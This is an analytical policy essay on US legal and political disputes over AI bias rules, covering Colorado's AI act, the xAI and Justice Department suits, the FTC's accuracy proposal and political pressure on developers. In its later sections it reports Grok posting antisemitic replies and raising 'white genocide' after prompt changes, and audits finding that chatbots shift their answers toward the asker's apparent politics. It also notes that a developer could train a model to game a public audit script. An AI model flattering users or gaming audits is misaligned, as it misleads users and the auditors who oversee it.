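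The evidence for older laws is indirect. The fourteen attorneys general say that enforcement deters discrimination, but they state this as a principle, not a measured effect. Interviews with US lenders by Black, Bogen and colleagues are more informative. If those lenders are typical, disparate impact law pushed lenders to test their models, but fear of disparate treatment claims made the models harder to correct.

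Notifying applicants about AI use could make the older laws more effective. Experts cited by Claims Journal think there are few lawsuits partly because applicants often don't know an employer used AI. Applicants will learn this from Colorado's notices, but they would still need group selection rates to prove disparate impact, and the 2026 act doesn't require anyone to calculate those.

Researchers could learn more by comparing how the same vendor's models treat similarly qualified applicants in states with and without these laws, before and after the laws took effect. If selection gaps narrowed in Illinois but not in neighbouring Indiana, that would be fairly good evidence that the law had worked. If a vendor changed its model for all customers at once, the comparison would miss the effect, but narrower gaps in every state at that time would suggest one. Vendors have the necessary records,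 but none of these laws requires them to share those records with researchers. The Colorado attorney general will report to legislators every January from 2028, but the act requires him to report only the number of enforcement actions and the number of companies he gave time to fix a violation.

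## The legal attack on anti-discrimination duties

Opponents of laws like Colorado's 2024 act argue that such laws are illegal. The US Justice Department contends that the act made companies discriminate by race and sex. Elon Musk's company xAI contends that it dictated what the company's chatbot Grok could say. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) contends that such state laws can push companies into deceiving their users. No court has ruled on these arguments. Colorado has replaced the act, but opponents could use each argument against other states' laws.

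### Equal protection

The Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution forbids states to deny anyone the equal protection of the laws. Courts usually strike down a state rule that sorts people by race unless the state can prove that it has a compelling reason and that nothing milder would work.

The Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado on 24 April 2026. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, explain that the department accuses the act of two violations. It "compels discrimination" by penalising unequal outcomes, and it "authorizes discrimination" by exempting efforts to increase diversity. The argument about compulsion has four steps:

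1. Colorado makes companies answer for differences in outcome between groups.
2. Every model produces such differences.
3. A company can remove them only by taking race or sex into account.
4. Colorado therefore makes companies discriminate, which the Constitution forbids.

The department is right that differences are nearly unavoidable, because even a well-calibrated model will usually select groups at different rates when their base rates differ. But the act made companies responsible only for "unlawful" differences.

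Companies can also reduce a gap without taking race into account in their decisions. The hospital program that underestimated Black patients' needs became fairer when researchers had it predict illness instead of cost, and neither version used race. The developer does need data on race to find the gap. The government argues in its complaint, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, that because of this kind of monitoring, "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".

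Colorado didn't order companies to equalise their pass rates between groups, though disparate-impact rules give them a reason to do so quietly. An employer that did this with separate cut-offs by race would break federal law. The legal question is harder when a lender trains many models and picks the one with the smallest racial gap, because the lender chooses the model with race in mind even though no applicant's race affects her score. The Supreme Court has not decided whether a state may require lenders to choose models this way.

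If a court accepted the department's compulsion argument, the same reasoning would threaten the disparate-impact rule in Title VII, which courts have applied since *Griggs* in 1971, because the federal government must also respect equal protection. Justice Antonin Scalia warned in *Ricci* that the Court would eventually have to decide whether disparate-impact rules are compatible with equal protection.

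The exemption for diversity is easier to challenge. It covered systems whose sole purpose was to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". Expanding a pool of applicants could be harmless. For example, an employer might use a model to advertise at colleges where it had never recruited, then judge everyone who applied by the same standard. But a bank's customers are people it has already accepted, so the wording might cover a model that approved some loans because of the borrower's race.

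The Justice Department (2026) calls the exemption a carveout for "discriminatory algorithms". Even on the broad reading, the exemption only removed such systems from Colorado's act, and federal laws against intentional discrimination in lending and hiring still applied to them. A court that found the exemption unconstitutional could strike down only the exemption and leave the duty to prevent discrimination in place, which is much less than the department wants.

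### Free speech

xAI had sued on 9 April, fifteen days before the department joined. Its complaint, quoted in Mealey’s' *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act* (2026), accuses Colorado of trying to "embed the State's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems". xAI argues that developing a model is a form of expression, because the developer decides what the model will say. If Colorado makes developers change those decisions to avoid "algorithmic discrimination", it compels them to express the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. The First Amendment generally forbids a state to do that.

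The claim that developers express themselves through a chatbot has good support. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as protected expression. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group that defends laws against algorithmic discrimination, accepts that some choices about a chatbot deserve the same protection. Its example is OpenAI's published instructions for ChatGPT to avoid gore and to answer factual questions from reliable sources.

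xAI told the court that Grok answers only to evidence and reason. KUNC's *Elon Musk’s xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026) gives reasons to doubt this. Musk has reportedly intervened several times to make Grok's answers more right-wing. In July 2025, after an update that told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims, Grok posted antisemitic replies praising Hitler. These episodes damage xAI's claim to neutrality but may help its legal case, because they suggest that Grok's answers reflect its owner's choices. The First Amendment protects a biased editor as much as a neutral one.

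The argument that Colorado's act regulated this expression is much weaker. The act covered systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending, and a conversation with Grok about racial justice involves no such decision. If an employer has Grok score résumés, the scores are text, but the employer uses them to reject applicants. The ACLU cites *Pittsburgh Press* (1973), in which the Supreme Court let a city stop a newspaper from listing jobs in separate columns for men and women. The Court reasoned that discrimination in hiring was "illegal commercial activity" and that printing the ads in a newspaper didn't protect them.

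xAI has a better point if one model does both jobs. Retraining Grok to close a gap in résumé scores could also change its answers about politics, much as an attempt to make Llama represent voters more fairly raised its predictions of Democratic votes. But xAI could correct a separate version for employers, or stop offering Grok for hiring.

xAI had a stronger case against the act's disclosure rules, which required developers to describe the risks of discrimination that their systems might create. The Supreme Court lets governments require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information". A list of training data probably qualifies, but a company's opinion on how its model might discriminate may not. Some critics of federal policy, including Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, share this concern. Their *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026)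 quotes a legal analysis arguing that transparency laws are harder to defend when they demand "assessments of possible bias".

xAI also argues that the act was too vague, that it regulated companies in other states and burdened trade between them, and that it violated equal protection. The complaint about vagueness has some force, because companies had no detailed rules to follow, although courts have long applied "reasonable care" in accident cases. The trade argument is harder to win since 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a similar objection to a California law on pork from other states. In a separate case against California's law on training data, a trial judge refused xAI a preliminary injunction, an order that would have suspended the law during the case.

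### Where the Colorado case stands

Colorado's attorney general agreed to the pause in enforcement that began on 27 April. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved it mainly to save everyone the cost of litigation, and did not rule on any of these arguments. xAI must ask for a preliminary injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules.

Chung's order also covers the act that replaced the 2024 law. It bars the attorney general from investigating or penalising violations that occur up to 14 days after the court decides xAI's request. If he adopts the rules on 1 January 2027, xAI files on 29 January and the court decides on 1 June, he could never pursue an employer for failing to post a required notice between January and 15 June. Nobody else has the power to enforce that duty. Cooper and colleagues say the attorney general's promise covers only xAI, but the order's wording does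 not limit it to xAI.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's copy of the court record, updated on 16 November, shows no substantive entries after April. EPIC, in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, suggests that the replacement act may make some or all of xAI's claims moot. The argument about compelled discrimination is the most likely to be moot, because the new act contains no duty to prevent discrimination. To revive it, the Justice Department would have to challenge the ordinary civil rights laws under which Colorado courts can still hold developers liable. xAI could more easily redirect its speech claims at the new act's documentation rules.

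### Order 14365 and the FTC's proposal

President Trump issued Executive Order 14365 in December 2025 to find ways to overcome state AI laws without waiting for Congress. He told the attorney general to create a task force to sue states. He also told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws by 11 March 2026, but it had not published the list by late April. The order gave the FTC 90 days to explain when federal law preempts, or displaces, state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models.

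The FTC published its proposal on 1 July, almost four months late. It relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and its argument also has four steps:

1. AI companies promise accurate results, both in their advertising and by selling AI as a tool for solving problems.
2. Users reasonably expect the company to aim for accuracy.
3. A company that secretly steers its model towards another goal deceives those users.
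4. A state law that requires such steering conflicts with Section 5 and must give way.

The evidence for what users expect is thin. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* notes that the FTC cites one developer's finding that, more than 90 per cent of the time, people accept a model's output without checking it. This shows that people trust models or are in a hurry, not that they expect a developer to put accuracy above every other goal.

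AI companies also advertise their models differently. The FTC quotes xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion" and Anthropic's description of Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure". Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF point out that these are different promises. Anyone who reads Anthropic's description can see that accuracy isn't the company's only aim.

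The FTC's main example of deceptive steering is a company that secretly trains a model to correct "historical injustices" in its answers to factual questions. The proposal also covers ordinary work to prevent discrimination. Companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminatory responses may be breaking Section 5, according to *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026).

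Hallucinations are exempt, although a company that understates how often they happen might still violate Section 5. The law firm Spencer Fane adds that the FTC does not object to companies blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks.

A company can also avoid liability by disclosing what it does. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) explains that a sentence in the terms of service would not be enough if the company's marketing still suggested that users get the most accurate answer possible. The disclosure has to be prominent and persistent enough to change what people expect. The FTC doesn't specify any wording, and it is unclear whether stating that a model complies with anti-discrimination law would be enough.

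The FTC uses Colorado as its main example even though the state has replaced its act. Under the new act, a court can hold a developer partly responsible for discrimination by a customer. The FTC appears to be concerned that developers will alter their models to protect themselves without telling anyone.

The commissioners voted 2–0 to release the proposal for comment. On 31 August the Federal Register still listed it as proposed, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version since.

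Civil rights and digital rights groups, state officials and think tanks, including the market-oriented R Street Institute (2026), commented on the FTC's proposal. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked the FTC to withdraw it. FDD, a national security think tank, argues in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) for treating the subject as consumer protection, because people now rely on AI for financial, legal and medical guidance and hidden manipulation could harm them.

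### Whether the FTC can displace a state law

*Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) argues that a policy statement can't preempt state AI laws because only Congress can. Public Knowledge and its co-signers cite a precedent. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission adopted a policy statement on internet freedom. It later issued an order to enforce those principles against the cable company Comcast, which had interfered with customers' file sharing. A federal appeals court threw out the order in 2010, writing that "policy statements are just that—statements of policy".

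This objection is correct, but the FTC can answer that Section 5, which Congress did pass, would displace the state law, and that the agency's statement only explains how. A court would then have to decide for itself whether the two laws conflict, either because a company can't obey both or because the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

The FTC's own disclosure remedy makes it hard to argue that companies can't obey both Colorado law and Section 5 of the FTC Act. A developer that adjusts a hiring model to avoid liability in Colorado and prominently tells every customer what it changed would comply with the state law and, by the FTC's account, with Section 5. Colorado doesn't forbid the disclosure, and it even requires developers to give documentation to the businesses that use their systems.

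The remaining argument is obstruction. Arnold & Porter suggest the FTC might argue that laws like Colorado's make secret distortion more likely, because developers will change their models in ways that are hard to disclose fully. But almost any regulation gives companies something to hide. A state safety rule that made cars heavier would tempt manufacturers to exaggerate their fuel economy, but nobody would conclude that the federal ban on false advertising overrides the safety rule.

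The FTC cites only one case on preemption, *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline* (1988), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Michigan law on the financing of gas pipelines. Congress had given a federal agency comprehensive control over the interstate gas trade, but it has given the FTC no such control over AI. The Senate removed a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a bill in July 2025, and Republicans dropped another attempt from a defence bill that December. Trump's order also calls for new legislation to preempt state laws, which suggests that his advisers didn't expect Section 5 to be enough.

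### Whether obeying a state law deceives anyone

EPIC also argues that complying with a state AI law can't violate Section 5, but that goes too far. Suppose a company advertises that its hiring model ranks applicants purely by predicted performance. To comply with a state law, it has reduced the influence of an input that helps predict performance but widens a racial gap. An employer who bought the model because of the advertisement has been misled, even though the company was obeying the law.

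But the company wrote the advertisement, not the state, so it can fix the deception by correcting its claim and leave both the model and the state law as they are. The FTC took this approach in its earlier AI cases, when it acted against companies for false claims about the accuracy of an AI-text detector and about a chatbot's ability to replace a lawyer. Sayyed (2026), in a comment published by the think tank TechFreedom, agrees with the FTC that AI products are not exempt from Section 5. The dispute is over companies that made no such specific claim.

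For those companies, the FTC relies on an implied promise. It concedes that reasonable people don't expect a model to produce content that is "clearly and unequivocally" outside the First Amendment's protection. The ACLU uses that concession against the FTC, arguing that illegal discrimination in hiring is also unprotected, so people wouldn't expect a hiring model to discriminate illegally either. This argument works well for a model that lowers applicants' scores because their names suggest they are Black, but less well for unequal pass rates, which are illegal only if the employer can't justify them. A developer may not know in advance whether the employer can.

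The ACLU also cites a survey in which 91 per cent of British adults said that developers should build AI to treat people fairly. The survey measures what British adults want, which may differ from what American users expect. The FTC could collect better evidence by showing employers an advertisement for a hiring model and asking what they would expect the developer to do if the most accurate version had a larger racial gap.

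Even then, the answer could depend on who was asked. The FTC has treated both the companies that buy a firm's tools and the workers those tools assess as consumers. An employer may expect the most accurate ranking available while the applicant expects a lawful one, so an appeal to "what users expect" can't decide between them.

There is also nothing to disclose if a correction doesn't make the model worse at its task. Since some corrections reduce accuracy and others don't, the FTC would need to prove a loss of accuracy in each model it challenged.

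### Who decides what is accurate

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF ask readers to imagine a federal agency applying the same policy to newspapers. The agency would announce that newspapers promise the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer. The groups argue that few people would call that consumer protection.

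The FTC would probably reply, as Arnold & Porter expect, that it is policing misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. This is a good answer when the statement is checkable. If a company advertises a 2 per cent error rate and the true rate is 10 per cent, the FTC can prove the claim false without taking a political position. But it can't prove in the same way that a chatbot failed to give the "best output" on reparations for slavery.

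The proposal also doesn't read as neutral. It names "so-called 'equity'" as an objective that might suppress accuracy, and concedes in a footnote that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw". An administration can also get facts wrong. The three groups point out that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a federal health agency, now states on its website that the claim that vaccines don't cause autism is not based on evidence. A World Health Organization committee had reviewed 31 primary studies and five meta-analyses and found no causal link. If the FTC followed the CDC's website, it could treat a correct answer as a distortion. A later administration could use the same power against models that give conservative answers on climate change.

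Disclosure reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a company would have to describe its own values as a departure from accuracy. The three groups suggest requiring developers to publish their system prompts instead. The prompts already exist, so publishing them would not force a developer to take a side. But publishing them would not show how a model was steered in training.

The free speech argument against Colorado therefore also applies to the FTC. If Grok's answers are xAI's speech, then Claude's are Anthropic's, and the federal government can't punish Anthropic for its view of equity any more than Colorado can punish xAI. Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026), in a comment published by the libertarian Cato Institute, come close to this position. They credit the FTC with drawing attention to free speech problems in state laws, but object to federal regulators deciding what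 makes a model accurate.

The argument is stronger against the FTC. Colorado can reply that its law concerns decisions about jobs and loans, while the FTC's main example is a chatbot's answer to a factual question. The FTC's position is secure only where it challenges a specific claim about a product. The Justice Department has so far avoided the tension, because in its complaint against Colorado it relies on equal protection and doesn't ask the court to treat a model's output as speech.

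The proposal could influence developers even if the FTC never wins a case, because investigations are expensive and the standard is vague. Public Knowledge and its co-signers expect uneven enforcement. They note that Trump has attacked Anthropic as a "woke company", while the FTC has taken no action against xAI over Musk's changes to Grok. The lack of action proves little yet, because the proposal isn't final and FTC investigations are usually confidential. If the FTC adopts the proposal, a case against xAI would be good evidence that it intends to apply the same standard to steering in either political direction.

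## Whether governments should press developers to correct bias, or to stop

Officials can influence an AI developer without passing a law, signing a contract or going to court. They can ask a company for documents, change the terms on which researchers work with the government, or attack a product in public. The Biden administration used informal pressure to encourage work against discrimination, and Republican officials have since used it to discourage much of that work.

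### Pressure without a law

On 13 March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to sixteen AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Adobe. The Associated Press' *Tech Industry Tried Reducing AI Bias* (2025) reports that he was investigating past efforts to "advance equity" in AI, and wanted to know whether the Biden administration had "coerced or colluded with" the companies to censor lawful speech.

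The House Judiciary Committee's list, *Letters*, describes these letters as requests for information, which a company can refuse, and uses the label "Subpoena" only for other items. News reports called the letters subpoenas, which a company is legally bound to obey. Jordan had subpoenaed eight technology companies in another inquiry two weeks earlier, so the recipients knew a subpoena might follow.

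The Commerce Department changed its terms for researchers in the same month. Its standards agency, NIST, ran a consortium of companies and universities that worked with the government's AI Safety Institute. Biometric Update reports that a new version of the consortium agreement removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from members' objectives. According to the Associated Press, members were to work on "reducing ideological bias" instead. The National (2026) reports that NIST renamed the consortium in May 2026 and shifted its focus to "AI innovation and adoption". NIST told existing members to sign an amendment accepting the changes.

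The Trump administration also cut hundreds of science, technology and health grants related to diversity. The cuts affect university researchers far more than companies, which don't depend on grants to build chatbots.

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI because their chatbots had allegedly ranked Trump last among the past five presidents on antisemitism. The Jerusalem Post reports that he called the answers "censorship". Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* points out that his complaint contradicts Jordan's. Jordan suspected companies of censoring their models, while Bailey in effect wanted them to censor more. The companies could hardly have satisfied Bailey by making their chatbots more accurate, since there is no record of the correct ranking.

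Public criticism can also work as a warning. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance brought up Gemini's historical pictures while Google's chief executive sat nearby. He promised that the administration would ensure American AI systems were "free from ideological bias".

President Joe Biden, by contrast, had told federal agencies in 2023 to use AI in ways that advance equity. His administration also persuaded leading developers to make voluntary commitments, which included research on bias and discrimination. A pledge to study discrimination is very different from an order to censor. Still, Jordan's suspicion isn't absurd, because a company may find it hard to refuse a "voluntary" pledge to a government that can regulate it.

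Michael Kratsios, Trump's science policy director, accused Biden's AI policies of "promoting social divisions and redistribution in the name of equity". Asked for examples, the administration cited a statement in a Biden-era research strategy that AI systems without proper controls can worsen "inequitable or undesirable outcomes". That statement is factually correct, and the hospital program that underestimated Black patients' illness is an example.

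### China's rule

China directly regulates political speech by AI models. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) describes a rule from August 2023 that requires AI-generated content to align with "socialist core values". The rule prohibits output that incites people to overturn the socialist system or harms the nation's image.

China's regulator reportedly makes each company prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test whether its model's answers are safe. The company also needs 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Developers can meet these demands with ordinary methods. They filter the training text, train the model to refuse, and add a program that checks the finished answer. Financial Times journalists watched a Chinese model, Yi-large, write an answer critical of President Xi Jinping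 and then replace it with a refusal.

Ball and Hackemann conclude that researchers who improve these methods are unintentionally building "a censor's toolkit". They don't want the research to stop, because the same methods keep models from helping people make bombs. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see or challenge it.

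No US official has imposed anything like China's list of forbidden questions, and the First Amendment would probably prevent it. But China's example shows what a government can get developers to do once it has the legal power to specify a model's values.

### What the pressure has changed

The best-documented effects are changes in wording. In early 2025 a watchdog group, The Midas Project, noticed that Google had removed references to diversity and equity from its responsible AI team's web page. Digital Watch's *Google revises AI team's mission statement, removing equity focus* lists "underrepresented groups" among the phrases Google replaced.

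The same group found that Anthropic had deleted several of its 2023 commitments from its website, including the one on bias research. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder, said the company still intended to honour them. In July 2026 Anthropic still listed research on discriminatory outputs and political even-handedness on its transparency page. The work evidently continued after the deletion, but the listing doesn't show how much of it the company does.

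Some public bodies changed what they work on. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and, according to Fortune (2025), said explicitly that it would no longer focus on bias. The change reduced testing capacity, but the US government may not have caused it, because the British government was also turning towards security and growth for its own reasons.

Pressure can also affect people whom no order covers. *Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research* (2026) describes a journal whose editors supported a paper on diversity but hesitated to publish it unchanged because of Trump's orders. They asked for its diversity content to be toned down, and one note suggested replacing "ensuring diversity" with "ensuring accuracy". The order in question concerned federal funding and did not govern what journals print. This single case shows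 that such caution exists, but not how common it is.

Evidence about companies' internal work is weaker. *Diversity and Inclusion in AI* (2025) states that many firms have scaled down or renamed their responsible AI programmes, but does not count the teams cut or tests dropped. Whether a team has been renamed does not show whether its work or staff has been cut.

Other effects are predictions. Value the Markets' *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* reports that Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of The Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, expected Trump's purchasing order to have "massive influence in the industry". Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist, invented a scale of skin tones that Google uses to make its cameras and image tools work better on dark skin. He told the Associated Press that he doesn't expect Google to abandon the scale, because the company wants customers in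 India and Africa, but he thinks funding for new projects of this kind could fall. If he is right, funding will fall most where fairness doesn't help sell products, as in software that screens job applicants.

No measurement appears to show that pressure from the US government has changed how a model treats people or answers political questions. *PoliticsBench* (2026) found that seven of eight models still leaned left in March 2026. The eighth, Grok, leaned right, but by too little to rule out chance.

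### How quickly an owner can change the answers

Grok is much better evidence of what an owner can do. In July 2025 a user asked it for the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it named misinformation and disinformation. Elon Musk promised to "fix that by morning". WBUR (2025) reports that the new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's concerns.

The New York Times tested the effect of such changes more systematically, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Reporters asked Grok 41 political questions under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time. By 11 July, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions. A version for businesses, which ran without these prompts, gave much more neutral answers, so the prompts probably caused most of the slant.

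The instructions were quick to write, but their effects were hard to control. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that Grok's answers on social issues moved left while those on economic issues moved right. People other than Musk could also make such changes. In May 2025 someone at xAI altered the prompt without permission, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions.

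Later changes are harder to trace. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) tested Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. Scripted users revealed their politics in small talk, asked about abortion and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Answers were scored from 0 (strongly anti-abortion) to 10. When Grok 3 took a position, it agreed with whoever was asking, averaging 9.2 with strong liberals and 1.9 with moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3 still gave conservatives conservative answers, but its answers to liberals averaged between 3.9 and 4.7.

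Most audits would have missed this change. Both versions usually declined to take a side, and if a refusal counts as a neutral 5, the average is

$$\text{average} = 5r + s(1-r),$$

where $r$ is the share of refusals and $s$ is the average score of the other answers. A model that refuses 90 per cent of the time and otherwise gives answers that score 1 would average 4.6, which looks moderate. Grok's overall average moved only from 5.10 to 4.72.

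Timoneda could compare the versions only because the February conversations had been saved. Grok 3 is no longer available, and nobody outside xAI can tell whether the company intended the change.

The effects of political pressure are also harder to measure because models' answers shift with the apparent politics of the person asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models moved eight times as far to the right for a self-described conservative Republican as they moved to the left for a progressive Democrat. One explanation is that models treat an unidentified tester as a liberal and already answer accordingly. Another is that models that lean left have less room to move further left. Either way, a researcher who words the questions differently from one year to the next could mistake a model's response to the wording for a change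 in its politics.

### Requiring correction

The privacy group EPIC and fourteen state attorneys general think governments should make companies deal with discriminatory outcomes. EPIC wants stricter rules in Colorado, and the attorneys general defend disparate-impact law. Their best argument is that the person harmed often has no other protection. A job applicant doesn't choose the employer's model and may never learn that it rejected her.

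The employer may have no reason to look for the error either. Suppose 40 excellent people apply for 10 jobs, 20 from each of two groups, and the model wrongly rejects half of the excellent applicants from one group. Those ten people lose a fair chance at a job, but the employer is no worse off, because it can still fill every job from the 30 excellent applicants who remain.

Opponents answer that a government can't require correction without deciding what counts as corrected. The common fairness measures conflict, so if the regulator doesn't choose one, the company has to guess. It may settle on equal numbers across groups because they are the easiest thing to show an investigator.

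Supporters have a good answer to the charge that such laws impose quotas, because disparate-impact law already lets an employer justify unequal results. This is less reassuring to a small company that can't afford to prove its case. An official guide to what evidence is enough would help such a company more than a broad duty to take care.

### Forbidding only intentional unequal treatment

One view is that the law should stop companies from deliberately treating people differently but should not regulate outcomes. President Trump's 2025 order on disparate impact comes closest to this view. Under such a law, a company can know whether it is complying, because it must judge each applicant without regard to race or sex but doesn't have to explain every difference between groups that history has produced. The rule also protects everyone in the same way, including the white and male applicants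 whom some recent models have scored lower.

But intent is an awkward test for a trained model. Nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI meant GPT-3.5 Turbo to give Black men's résumés lower scores. If the law requires proof that the developer or employer intended to discriminate, it could miss a model that scores the same résumé differently because of the name on it.

Defenders of the rule could fix this by asking whether the trait changed the result, whatever anyone intended, and using a paired test to find out. But the hospital program would still pass, because it didn't use race. Defenders might reply that a hospital has its own reasons to find its sickest patients and will correct such a mistake without being forced to. However, outside researchers discovered this problem after the program was in use, which suggests that those reasons aren't always enough.

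The administration doesn't apply the principle to politics, since the Energy Department's contract clause judges chatbots by their effects.

### Requiring disclosure

Ball and Hackemann prefer openness and competition. They want developers to release their alignment policies and data, at least to independent auditors, and they want many different models on the market because no single model will ever seem neutral to everyone. They compare this variety to journalism, where readers can choose among newspapers with different politics. Public Knowledge and its co-signers similarly asked developers to publish system prompts.

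With this approach, governments don't have to define fairness or neutrality. But users may not learn much from a published prompt about how the model will treat them. Timoneda found that Claude took a position on abortion in 35 per cent of its answers to strong conservatives and about 3 per cent of its answers to everyone else, while Google's Gemma refused every time. These results would have been hard to predict from either company's principles.

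Timoneda proposes that developers disclose how their models behave when tested. For a contested topic, a settled one and a trivial one, a developer would report how many users got an answer, whether users' politics affected whether they got one or what position the model took, and what the model's refusals implied. Auditors could check the figures by running the same scripts, without the developer's cooperation. But a developer could train its model to do well on a public script, so auditors would have to keep some questions secret.

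Disclosure also does little for people who can't choose which model is used on them. A voter who distrusts Grok can open another chatbot, but an applicant who distrusts an employer's screening model can only decline to apply. Existing civil rights laws would still protect the applicant, as supporters of disclosure can point out, but disclosure would then be an addition to those laws and would not settle the dispute over disparate impact.

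### Staying out of model outputs

Some libertarians want governments to leave model outputs alone, and Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño of the Cato Institute come close to this view. Ball and Hackemann disagree with it but offer a good analogy in its favor: people can write radical pamphlets in Microsoft Word, and nobody requires Microsoft to inspect the pamphlets.

Bailey's letter shows why the idea is attractive. If a state official can threaten a company over a ranking of presidents, companies have a reason to make their chatbots flatter whoever holds office.

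Critics reply that when governments give up the power to choose a model's values, that power stays with owners such as Musk, whom nobody elected. A libertarian can answer that people can switch chatbots much more easily than governments, which is a strong point as long as good alternatives exist.

The position works less well when an employer uses the output to reject people. A government could hold the employer responsible for the rejections and leave the developer free to build any model it likes. Employers would then have a reason to demand less biased models. A large bank could probably get one, but a restaurant owner who rents a screening tool for a few dollars a month has neither the data to find bias nor the bargaining power to get it fixed.

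### Why the power to set values matters to both sides

OpenAI and Google each report more than 900 million users a month. If 900 million people each asked one political question, a change that made 1 per cent of the answers one-sided would affect 9 million people. A newspaper with a new editor reaches far fewer people, and its readers, unlike chatbot users, can see that everyone gets the same paper.

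Chatbot users see only their own conversations, so they cannot tell whether the model treats other people differently. In Timoneda's test, OpenAI's model averaged 8.4 on abortion with strong liberals and 4.8 with strong conservatives. A strong liberal would think the model agreed with her, while a strong conservative would think it was moderate.

Ball and Hackemann warn that one country's rules can also affect users elsewhere if a developer applies the strictest rules to everyone. They also cite evidence that Western models give censored answers to prompts in simplified Chinese, without any government having to contact the developers, because the available text in that language already reflects state censorship.

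Powers over AI also outlast the officials who create them, and their successors can use those powers for different ends. The Biden administration had NIST set up its consortium in 2023 to support trustworthy AI. Within two years, the Trump administration was using the same agreements to replace fairness as a research goal with reducing "ideological bias". A later president could reverse the wording again.

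Some duties would be harder than others for a new government to reinterpret. If a law requires a model to give the same résumé the same score whatever name is on it, officials of either party can run the test and should get the same result. A requirement that models be "equitable" or "neutral" leaves much more to the judgment of whoever is in office.
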